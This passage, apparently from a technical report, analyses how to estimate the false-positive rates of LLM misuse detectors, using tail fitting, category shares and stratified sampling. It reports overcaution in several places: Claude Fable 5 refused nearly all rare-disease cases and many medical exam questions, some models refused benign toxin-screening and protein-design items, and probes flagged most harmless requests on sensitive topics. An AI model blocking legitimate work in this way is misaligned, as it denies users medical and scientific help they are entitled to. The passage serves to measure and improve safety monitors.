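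A negative shape on the logit scale, like Mistral Nemo's −0.18, also doesn't show that scores have an upper limit. Belzile and Davison fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to 10 million values from the top of a normal distribution and got a clearly negative shape, even though a normal distribution has no upper limit and a limiting shape of 0. An operator who took a shape of −0.18 literally would conclude that no benign request can score more than 5.6 scale units above the level, and that a threshold set there has a false-positive rate of exactly zero.

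### A result at one level out of five

If exceedances above a level u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape x and scale b, exceedances above any higher level v follow one with the same shape and a scale of b + x(v − u). The operator can therefore also check the model by fitting the tail at several levels and seeing whether the shape stays constant. Zhou requires the shape to change by less than 0.05 when the level moves two percentile points down or up.

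Zhou compared all six pairs of models at each percentile of the logit scores from the 95th to the 99th. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and they passed every other check. No pair met these criteria at the other four percentiles. Someone who checked only the 97th percentile could have reported that two models with equal average toxicity have different tails, but the result failed the stability check.

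Zhou says that Qwen's shape parameter, 0.008 at the 97th percentile, differs by more than 0.05 at both the 95th and the 99th. But the reported value at the 99th is −0.004, a difference of only 0.012. The rejection must therefore rest on the difference at the 95th, which is enough under the rule.

The check is also noisy. The samples overlap, since every score above a higher level is also above a lower one, and the variance of the change in shape is roughly the difference between the two variances. With 30,000 scores, there are 900 exceedances at the 97th percentile and 300 at the 99th. For a shape near 0, the standard error of the change is then

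√(1/300 − 1/900) = 0.047.

Even if the tail model were exactly right, the estimated shape would move by more than 0.05 between these two levels about 29% of the time, and both models in a pair would pass the whole check only about half the time. Zhou calls the tolerance heuristic. Loosening it would allow larger shape errors, and an error of 0.05 is already enough to turn a false-positive rate of 0.01% into 0.016%.

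Zhou afterwards chose the 99th percentile for the final comparison. The check cannot be completed at that level because it needs a level two points higher, which does not exist. The one pair of models with similar averages differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile, with overlapping intervals. Zhou concludes only that the study found no difference of the required size in that pair.

Passing the check would not show that the model fits, either. Belzile and Davison warn that plots of the shape against the level cannot show this, and that they are hard to interpret because the samples overlap. After reviewing more than 40 ways to choose a level, they recommend no single one. Most distributions change gradually from their bulk to their tail, so there is no correct level. An operator can at least fix a few candidate levels in advance and report the threshold that each one gives.

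### High scores from different kinds of text

Zhou also scored the saved completions by how improbable their words were on average, using Qwen's probabilities. This score has no upper limit, so it avoids the pile-up near 1. The Anderson-Darling test still rejected the fit for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles.

The highest-scoring texts included a stray end marker, a piece of JavaScript and some unnatural instructions about fonts. Zhou suggests that the tail mixes several kinds of text and that no transform would fix this. A misuse detector's highest benign scores could well come from a similar mixture of security questions, chemistry homework and violent fiction. Zhou had over 1,400 exceedances per model at the lowest of these levels. An operator with 100 or 200 might have the same problem without the test revealing it.

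### Scores above the highest one observed

All of these checks compare the model with scores the operator already has. Suppose benign scores follow the exponential fit exactly up to u + 5.5, but the 0.004% of requests above that point all score above u + 6.9. About 44% of samples of 20,000 would contain none of these requests. No check could distinguish such a sample from one drawn from a true exponential tail that happens to have no scores above u + 5.5. The threshold meant to flag 0.001% of benign requests would flag 0.004%.

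Lowering the level to the top 5% would give the operator five times as many exceedances and a more powerful test. But the extra exceedances are all below the old level, so they add no direct evidence about scores near the threshold.

The operator can test the extrapolation further down the tail. For example, they can fit the top 10% of a random 2,000 of the scores, which gives 200 exceedances, and use the fit to predict the threshold for a rate of 0.1%. The other 18,000 requests should then produce about 18 flags. A count of 40 would be a clear warning. A count near 18 would show that the method works between about the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, but the tail could still change above that.

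*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates similarly from a limited set of test queries to the risk of harmful model behaviour across a much larger deployment. It lists three possible improvements: testing the fit of each extreme-value distribution, adding uncertainty estimates, and modelling whether the test queries capture the tail at all. Better curve fitting would not achieve the last, because if the sample is missing a kind of benign request that scores very high, the remaining scores can still pass every check in this section.

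## Toxicology questions, fiction and other rare harmless requests

Some kinds of benign request are too rare to appear often in a small sample but score so high that they cause most of a detector's false positives. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested activation probes on harmless requests that each share a topic with a harmful one. In the main set of 70 such pairs, the probes flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests, but almost none of the 250 harmless prompts in a standard benchmark.

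### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In such a pair, one request might ask for help adapting malware for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs. Schwarz reviewed every draft and kept 450 pairs, divided into four sets. The primary set had 70 pairs.

The probes were simple. For each of five open models, Schwarz averaged the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. He then set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of another 100 harmful requests, so that the probe would detect about 95% of misuse. This rule puts no limit on the false-positive rate. With the thresholds fixed, the probes gave these results:

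| Model | Harmful requests flagged (of 70) | Harmless partners flagged (of 70) | XSTest prompts flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

XSTest is a benchmark of harmless prompts whose wording resembles unsafe requests, so an operator might well choose it to test hard negatives. The operator would measure a false-positive rate of zero for the Llama probe, with a 95% upper limit of 1.5%. But the same probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the pairs.

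The probes scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a harmless question on one topic often scored higher than a harmful one on another, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless questions well. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%.

Logistic regression, a support-vector machine and a small neural network, fitted as probes to the same activations, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Two further kinds of probe did better. Schwarz fitted them, on three of the models, to about 3,000 requests from 43 categories. On a separate part of that collection, each flagged 1 of 479 harmless requests. On the 70 pairs, at the same thresholds, they flagged 9 to 18 harmless requests, a rate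 about 60 to 120 times as high. These probes differed from the original ones in their training data, in the prompt format and in how they combined activations across tokens, so it is unclear which difference caused the improvement. Training classifiers directly on matched pairs reduced the average error to between 4% and 11%, so the activations contain much of the information a detector needs.

The rates in the table do not estimate how often a probe would flag real users. The pairs are synthetic, and Schwarz chose them to be hard. Other developers had altered two of the five models to refuse less. The labels are also debatable, because a language model that judged each request separately agreed with Schwarz's label on only 91% of the harmless ones. But leaving out the disputed pairs changed the false-positive rates by less than four percentage points. An operator with a strict false-positive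 target would also set a higher threshold than Schwarz did.

### Refusals of medical and biological questions

Production systems show similar differences in false-positive rates between kinds of request. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their fine-tuned classifiers did, but the paper does not report how much more often.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Claude Fable 5 eight sets of medical exam questions and diagnostic problems and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. *BioFirewall* (2026) covers a task closer to toxicology, in which language models screened 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign ones.

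| Benign requests | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | Claude Fable 5 | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
| Questions about tissue images (PathVQA) | Claude Fable 5 | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| Questions about biomedical abstracts (PubMedQA) | Claude Fable 5 | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| Medical licensing exam (MedQA) | Claude Fable 5 | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| Specialist board exams (MedXpertQA, text) | Claude Fable 5 | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
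| Benign items in toxin screening | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 100 (37%) |
| Benign items in toxin screening | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Benign items in toxin screening | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 (0%) |

A system's refusal rate can differ greatly between closely related categories. Opus 4.8 refused none of the rare-disease cases and at most 0.4% of the questions in the three text exams, but 18% of the benign items in toxin screening. Within the licensing exam, preclinical questions, which cover subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. That works out to refusal rates of about 30% for preclinical questions and 3% for the others.

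The subject mattered more than the wording for the rare-disease cases. Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. It refused 99.7% of the cases from one source, where severe childhood metabolic disorders predominated, and 48.8% of those from another, where the cases it answered were almost all adult autoimmune diseases. (The paper attributes these two percentages to the original prompt, but the counts they imply match only the second run.)

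These refusals could have come from the model itself or from a detector in front of it, and Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell which from outside. Most refusals of specialist exam questions were empty replies, which suggests that something blocked the request before the model wrote anything. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5, and that a flagged prompt either went to a weaker model or got no answer. A detector is therefore the more likely cause. Okonkwo and colleagues published their study in July 2026, before Anthropic updated its biology safeguards in August, so current refusal rates are probably lower.

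Anthropic reported at launch that the same model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average does not show the 99.4% refusal rate for rare diseases, but the two figures are compatible if few sessions involve them.

The toxin-screening study also shows how a false-positive rate can omit a category. *BioFirewall* computes each model's rate from only the items the model agreed to screen. For Sonnet 5, that leaves out 37 of the 100 benign items. Someone who needs those items screened would count each refusal as an error, which makes the error rate at least 37% across all 100.

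Refusals can also rise in one category without any gain in safety. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task, but one targets a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly regulated organism. A model's score is its refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus its rate on the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the dangerous prompts, so it must have refused more of the benign ones.

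None of these studies tested fiction, but the fictional threat in Zhou's toxicity data shows that fiction can reach the top of a score distribution. The rate at which a misuse detector flags stories depends on the detector and its policy, so the operator of a writing assistant would have to measure it.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

A category's effect on the overall false-positive rate depends on how common it is. Let wᵢ be the category share, the fraction of benign traffic that belongs to category i, and let fᵢ be the false-positive rate within that category. Every benign request belongs to exactly one category, so

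FPR = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

A category with a share of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 10% contributes 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. It uses up the whole of a one-in-ten-thousand target even if the detector makes no other mistakes. The following figures are invented, but they show how a plausible total might arise:

| Kind of benign request | Category share | False-positive rate in the category | Contribution to the overall rate |
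|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology questions | 0.1% | 10% | 0.010% |
| Violent fiction | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| Security questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| Everything else | 99.0% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| All benign requests | 100% | – | 0.015% |

A category that makes up one in a thousand requests produces two thirds of the false positives. The more of a category the detector flags, the rarer that category can be and still produce the same overall false-positive rate. Google's preferred probe flagged 6.71% of its short hard negatives. A category flagged that often would produce an overall rate of 0.01% if it made up 0.15% of requests. Schwarz's Llama probe flagged 99% of its harmless partners, and a category flagged that often would produce the same overall rate if it made up one in 10,000 requests.

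A random sample of 5,000 benign requests would contain about five toxicology questions. Each has a 10% chance of being flagged, so the expected number of false positives from this category is 0.5, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. With 30,000 requests, the expected number is 3 and the probability of seeing none falls to 5%. The smaller sample usually includes toxicology questions, but too few to give the operator reason to suspect a problem.

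Category shares also change. If a poison-control centre starts using the product, toxicology questions might go from 0.1% to 0.3% of benign traffic. The overall rate then rises from about 0.015% to 0.035%, even though the detector and its threshold are the same. An operator who knows the rate within each category can predict the new overall rate from the formula, but one who knows only the old overall rate has to measure it again.

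The formula also explains why two detectors with the same false-positive rate on WildChat can have different rates in deployment. Suppose that 1% of the calibration requests are scientific. A classifier flags 0.1% of every category, while a probe flags 5% of scientific requests and about 0.05% of the rest, which is also about 0.1% overall. On a product where 20% of requests are scientific, the classifier's rate is still 0.1%, but the probe's is 1.04%.

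### Why a fitted tail misses a rare category

If a category makes up 0.1% of benign requests, it can supply at most a tenth of the top 1% of benign scores, even if every request in it scores above the level u where the fit begins. An operator who fits a generalized Pareto distribution to that top 1% is therefore fitting mostly requests from outside the category. But the category can supply all of the top 0.01%, because only a tenth of its requests would need to score that high.

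With 20,000 benign scores, the fit uses 200 exceedances, at most about 20 of them from toxicology questions. A threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.01% should have two scores above it, and both may come from toxicology questions. The other 180 exceedances strongly influence the fitted curve, even if none of them is near the threshold.

To see the effect, suppose that 0.9% of benign traffic consists of ordinary requests that score above u, with an exponential tail and a scale of 1. Toxicology questions make up another 0.1%. They all score above u, and their tail is exponential too, but with a scale of 3. The true tail is then

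P(S > u + y) = 0.9% × e^(−y) + 0.1% × e^(−y/3).

The mean exceedance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An operator with unlimited data who assumes an exponential tail and uses this mean as the scale would get:

| Target rate | Threshold | True false-positive rate | Toxicology's share of the false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | u + 2.8 | 0.097% | 41% |
| 0.01% | u + 5.5 | 0.019% | 82% |
| 0.001% | u + 8.3 | 0.0065% | 97% |

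The fit would look almost exactly right if checked at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is nearly twice the target at 0.01% and more than six times the target at 0.001%.

Estimating the shape as well helps in this example. Matching the mean and variance of the exceedances gives a shape of 0.17 and true rates of 0.011% and 0.0013% at the two lower targets. But this result depends on how the toxicology scores are spread. If they all fell between u + 5 and u + 7, the same method would put the 0.01% threshold at u + 8.4, above all of them. The true rate would then be about 0.0002%, a fiftieth of the target, and the detector would miss misuse unnecessarily. The operator could not reliably tell these cases apart, because the sample has only about 20 toxicology questions and no labels identifying them.

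Extreme value theory still applies to mixed traffic. At high enough scores, the scale-3 tail of the toxicology questions dominates, and a fit that starts there would extrapolate correctly. In the example, toxicology questions make up at least 90% of the scores only within the top 0.012% of traffic. A sample of 20,000 has two or three scores that high, far too few to fit the tail.

Treating the categories separately makes more sense, because the overall tail is a weighted sum of the category tails, with the same weights as the overall rate. If the detector flags 10% of toxicology questions at the chosen threshold, a few hundred such questions are enough to count the false positives directly, and the operator does not need to extrapolate for that category.

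### Sampling a rare category on purpose

In stratified sampling, the tester draws a separate sample from each category and combines the results using the category shares. Suppose that a tester collects m benign toxicology questions and measures their false-positive rate f. If the share w is known exactly, the estimated contribution wf has variance

w² f(1 − f) / m.

If the tester instead draws n requests from all benign traffic and counts the false positives on toxicology questions, the variance is about wf/n. The two methods are equally precise when

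n = m / (w(1 − f)).

Suppose toxicology questions make up 0.1% of benign traffic and the detector flags 10% of them. A sample of 500 toxicology questions then estimates their contribution to the overall false-positive rate with a relative standard error of 13%. A random sample of all benign traffic would need 500/(0.001 × 0.9), or about 560,000, requests to match that precision. If the detector flags 50 of the 500 questions, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the category's false-positive rate is 7.5% to 13.0%. Multiplying by the 0.1% share gives an interval of 0.0075% to 0.013% for the contribution to the overall rate.

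This reduces the number of labels needed, but the tester still needs access to a lot of traffic. If toxicology questions make up 0.1% of requests, finding 500 real ones means searching about half a million requests. A program can do the search, so people only have to label the 500.

Stratified sampling measures one troublesome category very efficiently, but the other 99.9% of traffic still needs its own test. Suppose an operator raises the threshold until the detector flags only 10 of the 500 toxicology questions. The upper limit on the category's false-positive rate is then 3.65%, so the category adds at most 0.0037% to the overall false-positive rate. To keep the overall rate within 0.01%, the operator has to show that all other requests add at most 0.0063%. If each limit is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, so that both hold with 95% confidence, this takes about 58,000 other benign requests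 without a single flag.

Small category samples give imprecise rates. *RefusalBench* has 47 benign prompts, so a model that refused none could still have a refusal rate of up to 6% on requests of that kind. Weidener and colleagues ran each prompt five times, but repeated runs provide little information about how a model responds to other prompts. Schwarz divided the 70 harmless requests into ten subject categories of seven, so a single flag changes a category's rate by 14 percentage points.

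### Unknown shares and misclassified topics

An operator rarely knows a category share exactly and has to estimate it by sorting a random sample of N benign requests by topic. The relative standard error of the contribution is then about

√((1 − f)/(mf) + 1/(Nw)).

For 500 toxicology questions with a 10% false-positive rate and a true share of 0.1%:

| Requests sorted by topic (N) | Toxicology questions expected among them | Relative standard error of the contribution | Random benign requests needed for the same precision |
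|---|---|---|---|
| Share known exactly | – | 13% | 560,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 14% | 530,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 17% | 360,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 34% | 85,000 |

With only 10,000 sorted requests, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating what share of requests are about toxicology, and testing more toxicology questions would barely reduce it. Deciding whether a request is about toxicology is usually easier than deciding whether it is benign, so an operator can use a topic classifier to sort the requests.

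Topic classifiers also make mistakes, which can distort the estimate. Suppose one finds 80% of toxicology questions and wrongly labels 0.1% of other requests as toxicology. In a million benign requests that include 1,000 toxicology questions, it labels 800 of those questions and about 1,000 other requests, or 0.18% of the total. Suppose also that the misuse detector flags 10% of a hand-picked set of real toxicology questions. If the operator multiplies 0.18% by 10%, the estimated contribution to the detector's false-positive rate is 0.018%, nearly twice the true value of 0.01%.

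The operator can avoid this bias by sampling at random from the requests that the classifier labelled as toxicology. The detector flags about 4.4% of them, because more than half are about something else, so this group contributes 0.18% × 4.4% = 0.008%. The missing 0.002% comes from the 200 toxicology questions that the classifier overlooked, which are now part of "everything else". The sum is right on average if the operator samples both groups, but the overlooked questions are again a rare category inside a much larger one. They may also be unusual, since a question that avoids the usual toxicology vocabulary could be harder for the topic classifier to recognise and easier for the misuse detector to mistake for attempted evasion.

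### Synthetic prompts

Privacy rules or a lack of traffic may leave an operator with no real examples of a category. A language model can write 500 toxicology questions in minutes, but the resulting false-positive rate applies only to those questions. The rate will be too high if the operator asks for borderline cases, and probably too low if the operator asks for typical ones, because the model may then produce textbook questions.

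If an operator applied the 99% rate from Schwarz's Llama probe to a toxicology share of 0.1%, the estimated contribution would be 0.099%, ten times the figure in the earlier example. That estimate would be correct only if users' toxicology questions were as close to misuse as Schwarz's harmless partners. But toxicology questions also include ones like whether a houseplant is dangerous to cats, which a reasonable detector should give a low score.

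Synthetic requests also lack variety. The 70 pairs contain single English requests of 20 to 38 words, all drafted by one model. Real users paste in lab reports, ask follow-up questions and make spelling mistakes. Few people write to a chatbot in the style of a licensing exam, so exam questions don't resemble real use either. Matched prompts are more useful for comparing two detectors, or for finding out whether a detector reacts to the topic or to the requested action. *RefusalBench* keeps the task the same and changes only the protein for a similar reason.

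### Categories nobody thought of

An operator can sample a category separately only after realising that it might matter. Toxicology is an obvious category to sample for a detector of chemical-weapons requests. Lists of a sick child's symptoms are not an obvious one, but Fable 5 refused nearly all the cases in a rare-disease benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues had chosen the benchmark because it was still difficult for current models.

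A random sample partly protects against such surprises. If false positives from an unlisted category make up 0.01% of all benign requests, a sample of 30,000 benign requests has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If the same total is split evenly among ten categories, the sample would still contain three false positives on average, but each category would have a 74% chance of contributing none, so the operator would typically discover two or three of the ten.

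Live traffic is a better source of false positives, because reviewers who read the flagged requests see every kind in proportion to how often it occurs. They can sort the false positives by subject without a predefined list of categories. A category's false-positive rate is its number of false positives divided by its number of benign requests. The operator can use these rates to predict the effect of changes in traffic.

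If an operator discovers a category of harmless requests because one was flagged, estimating the category's contribution to the false-positive rate requires a fresh sample. Suppose the true contribution is 0.001%, and one request from the category is flagged in a random sample of 30,000. That single flag implies a contribution of 0.0033%, more than three times too high, and the operator would never have singled out the category without it. Another 500 requests of the same kind, excluding the one that prompted the search, would give a fairer estimate.
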